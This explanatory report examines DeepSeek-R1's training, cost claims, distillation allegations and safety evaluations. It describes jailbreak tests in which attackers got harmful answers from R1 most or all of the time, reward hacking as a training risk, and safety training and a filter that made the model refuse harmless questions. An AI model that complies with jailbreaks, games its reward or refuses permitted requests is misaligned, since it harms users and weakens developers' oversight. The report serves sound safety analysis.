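# The DeepSeek-R1 Technical Report and Its Missing Safety Evaluations

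## How was DeepSeek-R1 made, and do the report's claims hold up?

DeepSeek-R1 is a large language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. It is a "reasoning model", which means that before answering a question it writes out its working at length, and may try an approach, check it and start again. On tests of mathematics and programming it scored about as well as o1, the reasoning model that the US company OpenAI had launched in September 2024. DeepSeek is based in Hangzhou and has close ties to the hedge fund High-Flyer. According to UTS's *How Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek Made a Model that Rivals OpenAI*, DeepSeek began with a stockpile of 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips, and its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that US export controls on advanced chips troubled the company more than funding did. R1's release caused US stocks to fall sharply. Scientific American's *Secrets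 of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reported that users had downloaded the model 10.9 million times from the model-sharing platform Hugging Face by September 2025, a record for the platform.

Those downloads were possible because R1 has open weights. DeepSeek published the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, so anyone can run the model on their own machines or train it further. It released them under the MIT licence, which places very few restrictions on use. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models across academic fields, describes access to R1's weights and outputs as unrestricted.

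DeepSeek-AI's technical report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), has two main versions. The first came out alongside the model in January and covered its training and benchmark scores. The revised version passed peer review and appeared in *Nature* in September 2025, with a long supplement on data, costs and safety.

The chain of thought is the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer, and R1 shows this text to the user. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train a model to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model give an answer that its developer trained it to refuse. A system card is the document in which a developer reports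 a model's safety tests and known risks at release. The January report contained no safety evaluation of this kind.

### R1-Zero: reinforcement learning alone

Before R1, DeepSeek built an experimental model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, to see how far RL could go without worked examples. It started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which had learned to predict text from 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) but had not yet been trained as an assistant. V3-Base has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token. Developers usually put such a model through SFT before RL. DeepSeek skipped SFT because it hypothesized that human solutions would limit what the model could discover, since people tend to leave out the checking and second thoughts when they write out solutions.

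The training questions came from mathematics, programming, science and logic. All had answers that a program could check, so DeepSeek excluded mathematical proofs. The reward gave equal weight to accuracy and format. The accuracy reward depended on whether the final answer matched the reference answer or, for code, whether the program passed its tests. The format reward depended on whether the model put its reasoning between the required tags. Neither reward depended on whether the reasoning was sound. DeepSeek did not use a neural network to judge these tasks because, in large-scale RL, such judges are prone to reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what the reward was meant to measure.

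The training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares several answers to the same question. For each question the model writes 16 answers, and the algorithm converts each answer's reward r into an "advantage" A:

A = (r − mean) / std

The mean and standard deviation (std) are taken over the 16 rewards. Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right, ignoring the format reward. The rewards are four 1s and twelve 0s, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each right answer scores (1 − 0.25)/0.433, about +1.73, and each wrong one scores (0 − 0.25)/0.433, about −0.58. Training then makes the text of the right answers more probable and the text of the wrong ones less probable. If only one answer in 16 were right, it would score about +3.87, so a rare success on a hard question has a large effect. If all 16 were wrong, every reward would equal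 the mean and the model would learn nothing from the question.

To keep training stable, GRPO limits how much a single update can gain from changing an answer's probability. It also applies a small penalty when the model drifts from a reference copy, which DeepSeek replaced with the latest version every 400 steps. The older standard method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), needs a second network, often about as large as the model itself, to estimate the eventual reward from a half-finished answer. That estimate is hard to make when the model may later contradict its earlier working. In DeepSeek's own comparison on a smaller model, PPO performed nearly as well as GRPO after careful tuning, so the main reasons to use GRPO are that it needs fewer computing resources and is more convenient.

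The model's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% at the start of training to 71.0%, according to the January report. The final figure in the revised report is 77.9%. The answers also grew longer during training, although length was not rewarded. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent. While solving an algebra problem, an intermediate version of the model wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and restarted the derivation. DeepSeek presented this "aha moment" as evidence that RL can lead a model to reflect without being taught to.

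R1-Zero was still a poor product. Its reasoning was hard to read and often mixed English and Chinese. DeepSeek attributes the mixing to the base model's training data, which was mostly in those two languages. R1-Zero was also weak at writing and open-ended questions, which its reinforcement learning had not covered.

### The four stages of R1

DeepSeek built R1 to keep R1-Zero's reasoning ability and fix its other weaknesses. The first stage was a "cold start", a round of SFT on a few thousand long chains of thought. To make this data, DeepSeek used R1-Zero to generate solutions and kept the ones that were correct and readable. Human annotators and DeepSeek-V3 (the finished assistant built on the same base model) then rewrote them in a conversational first-person style.

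The second stage was RL on reasoning problems, much as for R1-Zero, but DeepSeek added a language-consistency reward to discourage the model from mixing languages in its chain of thought. The reward equaled the share of words in the target language. When DeepSeek tested it on a smaller model, language mixing got steadily worse without the reward and stayed under control with it. The reward left mathematics scores about the same but slightly lowered coding scores, which DeepSeek accepted for the sake of readable output.

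In the third stage, DeepSeek used the model from stage two mainly to generate training data. It sampled several answers to each problem in a large set of reasoning problems, kept the correct ones, and discarded chains of thought with mixed languages or long, messy paragraphs. This gave about 600,000 reasoning samples. Another 200,000 or so samples, some of them from V3's own fine-tuning data, covered writing, factual questions, translation and similar tasks. DeepSeek then went back to V3-Base and fine-tuned it on the combined set of about 800,000.

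The last stage was RL on both reasoning and general prompts. DeepSeek still used rules to score the reasoning problems. It scored the general prompts for helpfulness and harmlessness with reward models, which are networks trained to predict a preference or safety judgment. The stage ran for 1,700 steps, and DeepSeek used the general prompts only in the final 400.

The scores in the revised report show what each stage contributed. IF-Eval tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, and ArenaHard compares its answers with another model's on open-ended questions.

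| Model | AIME 2024 (%) | IF-Eval (%) | ArenaHard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 46.6 | 53.6 |
| After cold-start SFT | 59.0 | 71.7 | 77.0 |
| After reasoning RL | 74.0 | 72.0 | 73.2 |
| After SFT on 800,000 samples | 78.1 | 78.1 | 75.6 |
| R1 (after final RL) | 79.8 | 83.3 | 92.3 |

The cold start lowered the model's AIME score by almost 19 points, and the next two stages reversed the drop. The final R1 scored less than two points higher than R1-Zero on AIME, and it scored lower on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions (71.5% against 75.8%). The long pipeline mostly made the model more usable. Pure RL had already produced most of its ability in difficult mathematics, although the later stages also improved its programming, raising its rating on the competition site Codeforces from 1444 to 2029.

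### Benchmark scores and the distilled models

DeepSeek described R1 as "on par" with o1. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME 2024 against o1's 79.2%, and its Codeforces rating was 2029 against 2061. It trailed on GPQA Diamond, 71.5% to 75.7%, and by a wide margin on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, 30.1% to 47.0%. "On par" is therefore fair for competition mathematics and programming but too generous for factual knowledge. Small differences between the scores mean little, because DeepSeek had trouble accessing o1 from mainland China and copied o1's scores from OpenAI's reports instead of measuring them itself.

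A more serious worry is that R1 had seen the test problems during training. DeepSeek removed training texts that overlapped with test questions, including about six million in mathematics alone, but it acknowledges that this method misses paraphrases. A better check is a contest held after R1 was trained, such as the 2025 AIME, where R1 solved 75% of the problems and o1 solved 80%. R1's result was about five points below its 2024 AIME score, and a model that had mostly memorized answers would probably have dropped much further.

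Alongside R1, DeepSeek released six smaller models, made by distilling R1 into existing open models: four from Alibaba's Qwen family, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and two from Meta's Llama family, with 8 and 70 billion. DeepSeek trained them only with SFT, on the same 800,000 samples. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 72.6% on AIME 2024, while a Qwen base model of the same size scored 47.0% after more than 10,000 steps of RL instead. For a small model, distillation worked much better than RL. Even the 1.5-billion-parameter model beat OpenAI's GPT-4o on AIME, 28.9% to 9.3%. It also beat GPT-4o on the Codeforces coding test, but did worse on LiveCodeBench, another coding test, and on science questions.

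### What the training cost

The January report gave no cost for R1, and much of the press cited about $6 million, which is the figure for V3. The revised report put R1's cost at $294,000. DeepSeek ran 512 Nvidia H800 chips for about 198 hours to train R1-Zero (101,000 GPU-hours) and for about 80 hours to train R1 (41,000 GPU-hours). Creating the fine-tuning data took another 5,000 GPU-hours. DeepSeek assumed a rental rate of $2 per GPU-hour, so the total of 147,000 GPU-hours comes to $294,000.

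The $294,000 covers only the last stage of training. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts the cost of the underlying model at 2.788 million GPU-hours, or $5.576 million at the same rate, so R1's share of the combined $5.87 million is about 5%. The V3 figure explicitly excludes earlier research and trial runs, and the R1 figure leaves out the hours DeepSeek spent preparing for R1 with a 30-billion-parameter model on A100 chips. Both also omit salaries and data purchases, as *How DeepSeek Did It* pointed out about the V3 figure. In the week after the release, Fortune (2025) quoted Gavin Baker of the hedge fund Atreides Management, who called the $6 million price tag wildly misleading because of such omissions.

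The V3 number is plausible, however, within its narrow definition. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used general formulas to estimate from the model's size and data that the training run took about 2.5 million GPU-hours, close to DeepSeek's 2.8 million. This is a consistency check rather than an audit, but it makes it less likely that DeepSeek grossly understated the final run. The cost of the whole programme remains unknown. The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* cites outside estimates for V3 that range from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars.

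### Did DeepSeek train on OpenAI's outputs?

Soon after the release, the press reported that OpenAI researchers suspected DeepSeek of training R1 on the outputs of OpenAI's models. If so, part of R1's ability would come from those models, and its cost would be low partly because OpenAI had already paid to develop them. Just Security reports that in 2024 Microsoft's security researchers saw people with alleged links to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API, and that David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, spoke of "substantial evidence". In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic accused DeepSeek and other Chinese firms of distilling their models on a large scale, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

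The most detailed accusation came on September 8, 2026, in a joint advisory from the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. According to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the agencies allege that DeepSeek had run an organized distillation campaign since late 2024 that helped train V3 and R1. They also call the $5.6 million figure misleading because it omits the true cost of the data. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reported that a Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the allegations as an attack on China's AI development and that DeepSeek did not respond to a request for comment.

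The advisory is weaker evidence about the original R1 than it first appears. Most of the models it lists as DeepSeek's targets, including Claude 3.7, GPT-5 and Grok 4, came out after R1's release in January 2025, so they cannot have contributed to it. Of the models in SecureWorld's list, only some of the GPT-4 variants are old enough. The allegation may better fit the updated versions of V3 and R1 that DeepSeek released later in 2025.

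DeepSeek's denial is also narrower than it sounds. The company told Nature's referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. The revised report adds that V3-Base learned only from ordinary web pages and e-books, but that some of those pages contained "a significant number of OpenAI-model-generated answers", so the base model may have picked up knowledge from other models indirectly. DeepSeek says it did not deliberately add such material in the final phase of V3-Base's training. Outsiders can't check any of this against the data. The revised version posted online in January 2026 announces the public release of the SFT and RL data but gives the address as "xxx".

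DeepSeek also applied its RL method to Qwen2-Math-7B, a small mathematics model released in August 2024, a month before o1. The trained model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the version that Qwen's developers had tuned to follow instructions. The base model cannot have learned from o1's outputs, so the method can produce gains without them. The experiment does not show whether DeepSeek also used OpenAI's outputs to train R1.

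### Replication and the "aha moment"

The report's central technical claim, that pure RL can reach very high performance, has held up well. Other laboratories soon tried DeepSeek's recipe, and Hugging Face started a public project, Open-R1, to rebuild the missing parts. Lewis Tunstall, a Hugging Face engineer who refereed the Nature paper, told Scientific American that he could not be completely sure that R1 had never trained on OpenAI's examples. But the replication attempts suggested to him that the recipe was probably good enough without them, and he thought the evidence for pure RL's high performance was "fairly clear".

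The claim that the model taught itself to reflect has held up less well. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University and another of the referees, set out the objections in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*. RL of this kind needs a base model that already guesses right some of the time, because a question it never answers correctly gives no training signal. On this view, training mostly moves an answer already among the model's likely guesses to the top of the list. And because the reward depends on the outcome, every token in a successful answer gets the same credit, including those in dead ends. Kambhampati considers it a delusion to conclude from such training that the model has learned something about the process of reasoning.

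DeepSeek's own findings support much of this. Its early RL runs on a 7-billion and a 16-billion-parameter model brought no meaningful improvement on AIME, and substantial gains came only with larger models. The later success with Qwen2-Math-7B suggests that a small model can also work if it has been trained on enough mathematics. The revised report acknowledges that V3-Base's web training data contained many reasoning traces, so the habit of stopping to say "wait" may not have originated in RL. Some of the late increase in "wait" may also simply reflect a higher limit on answer length. The word became common only after about step 8,000 of 10,400, and at step 8,200 DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an answer, which it says caused a jump in both length and accuracy.

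The finished R1's humanlike voice is partly a design decision. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid the first person, and DeepSeek chose cold-start examples that say "I" because users find them more engaging. DeepSeek toned down its humanlike descriptions of the model in response to the referees' comments, and the supplement now warns that the vivid style "may elicit unwarranted trust from users" and mainly reflects DeepSeek's engineering.

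## What did DeepSeek's own report say about safety?

The January version of *DeepSeek-R1* discusses safety in only a few sentences. DeepSeek says that in the final RL stage it rewarded helpfulness based only on the final answer, to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning, but judged harmlessness on the whole response, including the chain of thought. Judging the whole response was sensible for a model that shows its reasoning, because a user can copy dangerous instructions from the chain of thought even when the final answer is a refusal. DeepSeek gave no figures on whether this approach worked.

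The only safety-related number in the January report concerns a side effect of safety training. R1 scored 63.7% on Chinese SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions in Chinese, while the older DeepSeek-V3 scored 68.0%. DeepSeek attributed the lower score to "safety RL", the part of the final RL stage that rewards harmless answers, which it said had led R1 to refuse some of the questions. It wrote that R1 could have scored over 70% without safety RL, but did not specify which questions R1 refused. In the stage-by-stage scores that DeepSeek published later, the version of the model just before the final RL stage scored 66.9%, and no earlier version scored higher. The figure of over 70% presumably comes from a separate training run that DeepSeek has not described.

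The January report ends by listing four limitations, none of which concerns safety. R1 was worse than V3 at tasks such as function calling and role-play, it mixed languages, it was sensitive to the wording of prompts, and it had improved little on software engineering. People who downloaded R1 that month had no figure from DeepSeek for how often it would comply with a harmful request.

### How DeepSeek trained R1 to be harmless

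The revised report adds details about the safety training. DeepSeek collected 106,000 prompts with model-written responses, labelled "safe" or "unsafe" according to guidelines, and trained a reward model to tell the two apart. This model rates each response by itself, whereas the helpfulness model learned from 66,000 pairs of responses in which one was clearly better. Every general prompt belonged to either the safety set or the helpfulness set, and a response earned only the reward for its own set. A flat refusal to a safety prompt could therefore score as well as a careful and informative answer. This may partly explain why safety RL made R1 refuse harmless factual questions, although DeepSeek does not give a reason.

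DeepSeek had kept neural reward models out of its reasoning training because of reward hacking. It needed them in the final stage because no simple program can check whether an answer is harmless. It used them only in the stage's last 400 steps, having found that longer training on their scores may lead to reward hacking. This left little room for safety training. Each step of the earlier reasoning RL used 32 questions, and DeepSeek says it kept most of the settings for the final stage. If it kept this one, the model saw about 12,800 questions in those 400 steps, divided among safety, helpfulness and reasoning. By comparison, R1-Zero trained on reasoning problems for 10,400 steps. DeepSeek acknowledges that a model-based reward becomes easier to exploit as training goes on, and it hopes for more robust reward models in future.

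### The risk control system

DeepSeek's online service has a further safeguard, which the company calls the risk control system. After each exchange, the system compares the user's message with a list of keywords. If it finds a match, it sends the message and R1's answer to DeepSeek-V3 in a prompt that asks for a review against 11 standards. The service can then retract the exchange. The standards cover crime, self-harm, discrimination and private data. They also require compliance with "local policies", forbid advice on bypassing network restrictions, and rule out promises a chatbot can't keep, such as to sign a contract.

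Because of the keyword step, V3 doesn't have to review every conversation, but it also never reviews harmful requests that contain none of the listed words. A larger problem is that the system does not come with the open weights. DeepSeek published the review prompt and recommends that developers build something similar, but it did not publish the keyword list, and the MIT licence doesn't require anyone to follow the advice.

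### Results with and without the filter

DeepSeek reported R1's results both with and without its risk control system. The three most important tests are HarmBench, an in-house test and a jailbreak test. HarmBench is a public set of 400 harmful requests for testing whether models refuse. The in-house test has 1,120 questions, made up of 20 in Chinese for each of 28 kinds of harm and their English translations. For the jailbreak test, DeepSeek randomly combined the in-house questions with a collection of 2,232 jailbreak templates. A version of OpenAI's GPT-4o judged the answers in all three tests, and DeepSeek reports that GPT-4o's verdicts on a sample of in-house answers matched human verdicts more than 95% of the time. A question counts as "rejected" if the model or the risk control system declined it without giving a useful reply.

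| Model | HarmBench: safe (%) | In-house: unsafe (%) | Jailbreak: unsafe (%) | Jailbreak: rejected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 83.3 | 10.7 | 26.2 | 21.9 |
| o1 | 84.0 | 9.0 | 12.1 | 79.8 |
| GPT-4o | 72.7 | 22.0 | 30.4 | 57.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 83.0 | 13.8 | 29.7 | 25.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3, no filter | 67.0 | 17.6 | 36.4 | 8.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3, with filter | 96.0 | 5.3 | 2.3 | 46.5 |
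| R1, no filter | 35.0 | 25.2 | 85.9 | 1.9 |
| R1, with filter | 89.3 | 8.5 | 4.3 | 87.3 |

R1 had the worst safety result of any model on all three tests without the filter, but was among the best with it. The filter achieved this mainly by rejecting questions. Under jailbreak, it reduced the share of unsafe answers from 85.9% to 4.3%, but the filtered service rejected 87.3% of the questions and gave a safe, useful reply to only about 8%. The filter also made ordinary use more restrictive, raising rejections on the in-house test from 5.6% to 27.3%.

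DeepSeek attributes R1's poor HarmBench score to questions about intellectual property, and gives the example of R1 supplying the lyrics of "What a Wonderful World" on request. Such questions can explain only part of the score. R1 failed 65% of the test, and copyright requests make up 100 of HarmBench's 400. If DeepSeek used the full set and R1 failed every copyright request, those failures would account for 25 of the 65 percentage points, and the other 40 would have to come from other requests.

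The chain of thought also lowered R1's HarmBench score. When DeepSeek hid it and scored only the final answer, the unfiltered model's score rose from 35.0% to 58.0%. In almost a quarter of cases, R1's final answer passed but its visible reasoning did not. DeepSeek had designed the harmlessness reward to prevent this, so the training seems to have worked less well on the reasoning than on the answers.

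### Is R1 at a "moderate level" of safety?

*DeepSeek-R1* concludes from these tests that the model's inherent safety is "generally at a moderate level", comparable to the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, and that the risk control system raises it to a "superior standard".

On plain questions, R1 was roughly as safe as GPT-4o. R1 gave unsafe answers to 25.2% of the in-house questions, and GPT-4o to 22.0%. DeepSeek also translated the test into 50 languages, giving 9,330 questions, and scored each reply 5 points if safe, 4 if rejected and 0 if unsafe. Unfiltered R1 earned 74.2% of the possible points and GPT-4o 75.2%. R1 scored above 60% in every language, while GPT-4o fell below that mark in two. On five other public benchmarks, R1 scored between 94.8% and 97.5%, close to its rivals. Those benchmarks do little to distinguish the models because nearly every model in the comparison scored above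 90%. One of the benchmarks, BBQ, measures social bias rather than willingness to help with harm.

Under jailbreak, R1 gave unsafe answers 85.9% of the time, compared with 30.4% for GPT-4o. R1's rejection rate also fell, from 5.6% on the plain questions to 1.9%, while every rival model's rose. An attacker would use jailbreaks, so a summary of R1's safety that omits this result is too favourable.

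The comparison is unfair to R1 because DeepSeek tested other companies' models with whatever filters those companies had in place. GPT-4o's 30.4% therefore reflects a whole service, while R1's 85.9% is for the model alone. DeepSeek also argues that open models do worse under jailbreak because they lack a filter when people run them locally. But a missing filter can't explain why R1 scored almost 50 points worse than V3, which has the same developer and base model and gave unsafe answers only 36.4% of the time without its filter. Something in R1's training or its long reasoning made it much easier to jailbreak. The safety report does not specify whether the judge read the chain of thought in this test. If it did, harmful reasoning followed by a safe answer could account for some of the gap.

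In DeepSeek's in-house tests, R1 and V3 gave unsafe answers at similar rates on discrimination (19.7% and 20.3%), but R1 did much worse than V3 on illegal activity (28.9% to 17.3%) and harm to people (32.5% to 17.5%). The unfiltered R1's rate on illegal activity was the highest of any model tested. DeepSeek nevertheless writes that R1 "performs exceptionally well" on questions about illegal and criminal behaviour, which is true only of the filtered service, whose rate was 6.6%.

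DeepSeek is franker in its ethics statement, which it also added in the revised report. It acknowledges that a jailbroken R1 can produce plans for making explosives, that better reasoning makes such plans more workable, and that further training of a public model could undo its safeguards.

### What peer review changed

DeepSeek submitted the paper to *Nature* on 14 February 2025, and eight reviewers examined it over several rounds, according to *DeepSeek sets example for AI firms to have work peer reviewed* (2025). Scientific American reported that DeepSeek added details about the model's safety and training data in response to the reviewers' comments. The supplement to the published paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), has a five-part section on safety.

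The dates support this account. In April 2025, DeepSeek took most of its public benchmark scores from HELM, an independent leaderboard run at Stanford University. Its own tests include Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released ten days after DeepSeek submitted the paper. DeepSeek therefore assembled these comparisons during the review, at least a month after it made R1's weights public. It may have run other safety tests before the release, but it has not published any.

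The review did not satisfy everyone. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, which introduces a published critique of the study, lists limited safety evaluations among the ethical and safety risks that the study overlooked. One such limit is that a fixed set of questions and jailbreak templates cannot show how well a model resists someone who changes tactics after each refusal. The critique also faults the study for describing the training data vaguely and not addressing who is accountable for what the model writes.

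### What the revised report still leaves out

The largest omission is dangerous-capability evaluation, which tests whether a model could give real help with grave harm such as a biological weapon or a cyberattack. DeepSeek's tests record whether R1 answered a harmful question, but not whether the answer would have worked. The omission matters more for a strong reasoning model than a weak one, as the ethics statement implies.

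DeepSeek also reports no red-teaming (deliberately searching for ways to make a model misbehave) by outside experts. The only outside measurements are the HELM scores. DeepSeek warns that further training could remove R1's safeguards, but it did not measure how easily.

The safety tables also omit the six distilled models, which had only supervised fine-tuning and so never went through safety reinforcement learning. These are the versions that someone with an ordinary computer is most likely to run.

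OpenAI published a system card for o1 in December 2024, about six weeks before R1 came out. It rated the model's risk as "medium" for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats and for persuasion, and "low" for cybersecurity and autonomous action. Two outside organizations, Apollo Research and METR, tested the model for scheming and autonomous abilities.

| Subject | o1 system card | R1, January report | R1, revised report |
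|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | Results | No results | Results |
| Jailbreaks | Results | No results | Results |
| Dangerous capabilities | Results and risk ratings | Nothing | Nothing |
| Outside red-teaming | Yes | None reported | None reported |
| Deceptive behaviour | Results | Nothing | Nothing |
| Training method | Brief outline | Detailed | More detailed |

OpenAI has not always met this standard. It launched Deep Research, a research tool built on its o3 model, at the start of February 2025 but did not publish the system card until later that month. Still, DeepSeek took eight months to publish any safety results for R1, and those results cover only the first two rows of the table.

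### The case for DeepSeek's openness

The last row of the table is the core of DeepSeek's defence. OpenAI told readers much more about o1's risks, but very little about how it made the model. DeepSeek published R1's weights and explained its training in enough detail for others to try the method. Kambhampati, one of the referees, told Science News that by submitting to peer review "DeepSeek basically showed its hand", which lets others verify and improve the work. R1 is thought to be the first major language model to be peer reviewed. Tunstall, another referee, called this "a very welcome precedent" in Scientific American and argued that without such openness it is very hard to judge whether these systems pose risks. Zhu Xiaohu, who founded the Center for Safe AGI in Shanghai, predicted in *DeepSeek sets example for AI firms to have work peer reviewed* that the R1 paper would become a template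 for the industry.

DeepSeek also deserves credit for publishing its own unfiltered results, including the 85.9% jailbreak figure, the most damaging number in the paper. If it had reported only the filtered service, as it did for its rivals, R1 would have looked as safe as o1 on the in-house test.

DeepSeek's openness is uneven. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, part of the December 2025 edition of an index that grades AI developers on what they disclose, gave DeepSeek 4 out of 15 points on the first 15 indicators, all of which concern data. DeepSeek earned them for explaining its use of synthetic data and, in general terms, how and why it filters the data it collects. The graders credited the Nature paper with clarifying which models had generated the synthetic data, so peer review did improve DeepSeek's disclosure. DeepSeek scored zero on its web crawling, its licensed data,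 and the instructions and working conditions of the people who produce data for it. It also hasn't published the guidelines behind the 106,000 "safe" and "unsafe" labels used in its safety training, or said who applied them.

DeepSeek's later models still have the weakness that its R1 tests exposed. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, May 2026) reported that low-skill attackers could bypass DeepSeek-V4-Pro's built-in safeguards in 98% to 100% of attempts, in areas including cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. One public jailbreak written for the model's predecessor worked without changes.

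## What did outside testers find?

On 31 January 2025, months before DeepSeek published its own safety figures, Singer, Karbasi and colleagues at Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania reported the results of running an automated jailbreaking program against R1 and several rival models. The program obtained a compliant answer from R1 to every harmful request in the test, an attack success rate of 100%. The researchers had drawn the 50 requests at random from the 400 in HarmBench. They set the temperature, which controls how much chance affects a model's choice of words, to 0 so that the results would be reproducible. The tests cost less than $50 in total. Software checked whether the model had refused, and people verified the jailbreaks.

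Some of the other models did almost as badly. SecurityWeek's *DeepSeek Compared to ChatGPT, Gemini in AI Jailbreak Test* reported a rate of 26% for OpenAI's o1 and between 36% and 96% for the rest. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was at the top of that range, as TechRadar's *DeepSeek ‘incredibly vulnerable’ to attacks, research claims* also reported. The rate was 86% for GPT-4o and 36% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Cisco tested the early "preview" version of o1.

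Fifty requests are enough to show that R1 was very easy to jailbreak, but too few to show that it was easier to jailbreak than Llama. If an attack works on each request with probability p, it works on all 50 with probability p⁵⁰. Setting p⁵⁰ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 0.942, so R1's true rate is above about 94% with 95% confidence. Llama's 96% is within that range, and a model with a true rate of 96% would fail all 50 requests about 13% of the time (0.96⁵⁰ ≈ 0.13), so luck could easily explain the difference between R1's 50 failures and Llama's 48. Luck is unlikely to explain the gap between R1 and GPT-4o, which blocked seven requests, and it can't explain the gaps with Claude and o1.

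The sample also mixed requests of very different seriousness. About 12 of the 50 were probably HarmBench copyright requests, and each counted as much as a request for malware.

### Did the training method weaken R1's safety?

Singer and colleagues suggested that DeepSeek may have weakened R1's safeguards by training it cheaply, and they named distillation, reinforcement learning and the model's evaluation of its own reasoning as the methods involved. Their study could not test this because it compared finished models from different companies, and those models also differ in size, data, safety training and filters. A proper test would compare two models that differ only in the training method.

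Cisco's own results are evidence against a simple version of the idea that R1's training methods weakened its safety. The o1 preview, which is also a reasoning model, resisted best, while Llama 3.1, which is not, did about as badly as R1. Distillation can't have weakened R1 itself, since DeepSeek used it to make the six smaller models from R1. TweakTown's *DeepSeek AI found to be stunningly vulnerable to jailbreaking* quotes DJ Sampath, a Cisco vice president, who told WIRED that DeepSeek had saved money and had perhaps not invested in thinking through safety. On his account, the safety work was missing and the reasoning training did no damage.

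*The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence. It is an academic study by researchers at two University of California campuses and Cisco, which partly funded it. They compared R1 with DeepSeek-V3, and the distilled 70-billion-parameter R1 with Llama 3.3, the model DeepSeek had built it from. They included OpenAI's o3-mini as a commercial reference and used GPT-4o to judge the answers. The policy test has 5,694 requests that break government regulations or company rules. The two cyber tests have 377 requests for help with attacks and 500 attempts to make the model misuse a tool that runs code. The jailbreak test has 810 prompts.

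| Model | Policy: safe (%) | Cyberattack: safe (%) | Code tool: safe (%) | Jailbreak: attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38.8 | 14.6 | 82.2 | 84.6 |
| R1 | 51.6 | 7.4 | 49.6 | 73.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52.9 | 27.1 | 70.4 | 82.1 |
| R1 distilled into Llama 70B | 46.0 | 22.3 | 43.2 | 74.6 |
| o3-mini | 70.1 | 80.9 | 95.4 | 56.6 |

R1 was safer than V3 on the policy test and under jailbreak, but less safe on both cyber tests. DeepSeek's own jailbreak test had the opposite result, with unfiltered R1 doing far worse than unfiltered V3. The two teams used different prompts and judging instructions, and their disagreement is a reason not to treat any one jailbreak rate as a fixed property of a model. Some of the difference between R1 and V3 could also come from V3's separate safety training.

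The Llama pair is a cleaner comparison because DeepSeek fine-tuned a finished model on R1's 800,000 samples. The distilled model was less safe than the original on the three tests of plain requests in the table and in a simulated phishing exercise, where it attacked in every conversation, compared with 96% for Llama. Zhou and colleagues conclude that distillation reduced safety "consistently in all the safety tests", but in their own figures, jailbreaks succeeded less often against the distilled model than against Llama.

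Even the losses may have little to do with reasoning. Earlier research, which Zhou and colleagues cite, found that ordinary fine-tuning can unintentionally weaken a model's refusals. Separating the effect of reasoning from that of fine-tuning would require a second copy of Llama fine-tuned on examples without long reasoning, which the study did not include. Reasoning can also help. R1 usually refused a request when its chain of thought included a safety check that found the request unsafe. But R1 often skipped this check, or made it and was still persuaded to comply.

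Sampath's explanation therefore fits the evidence better than Cisco's published one. R1's safety RL was brief, and OpenAI's reasoning models did best in both studies, although hidden filters may have raised their scores.

### Four reports from security companies

Four security companies published their own tests at about the same time. Enkrypt AI released its *Red Teaming Report* (2025), and Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, released *Recent Jailbreaks Demonstrate Emerging Threat to DeepSeek*. The Qualys results appeared in Bachwani's *DeepSeek Failed Over Half of the Jailbreak Tests by Qualys TotalAI* (2025). Adversa AI compared seven models in *AI Red Teaming Reasoning LLM US vs China* (2025).

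| Company | Version tested | Number of prompts | Failure rate | What it sells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enkrypt AI | R1, presumably full | Not stated | 45% harmful content, 78% insecure code, 13% chemical, biological and cyber, 6.68% toxic text | AI guardrails |
| Unit 42 | A large distilled model | Not stated | Not stated | Security products |
| Qualys | Distilled Llama 8B | 885 jailbreaks, 891 other tests | 58% of jailbreaks, 61% of other tests | TotalAI, an AI security platform |
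| Adversa AI | R1, presumably full | 4 | 4 of 4 | AI red teaming |

All of these companies had a commercial reason to find problems. Their results may still be right, but the motive makes the missing details harder to excuse. Without the number of prompts, readers can't calculate a margin of error for Enkrypt AI's percentages or for its claim that R1 was 11 times as likely as o1 to produce harmful content. Some of its published "failures" are also mild. Its example of dangerous chemical information is a textbook-level account of how mustard gas damages DNA.

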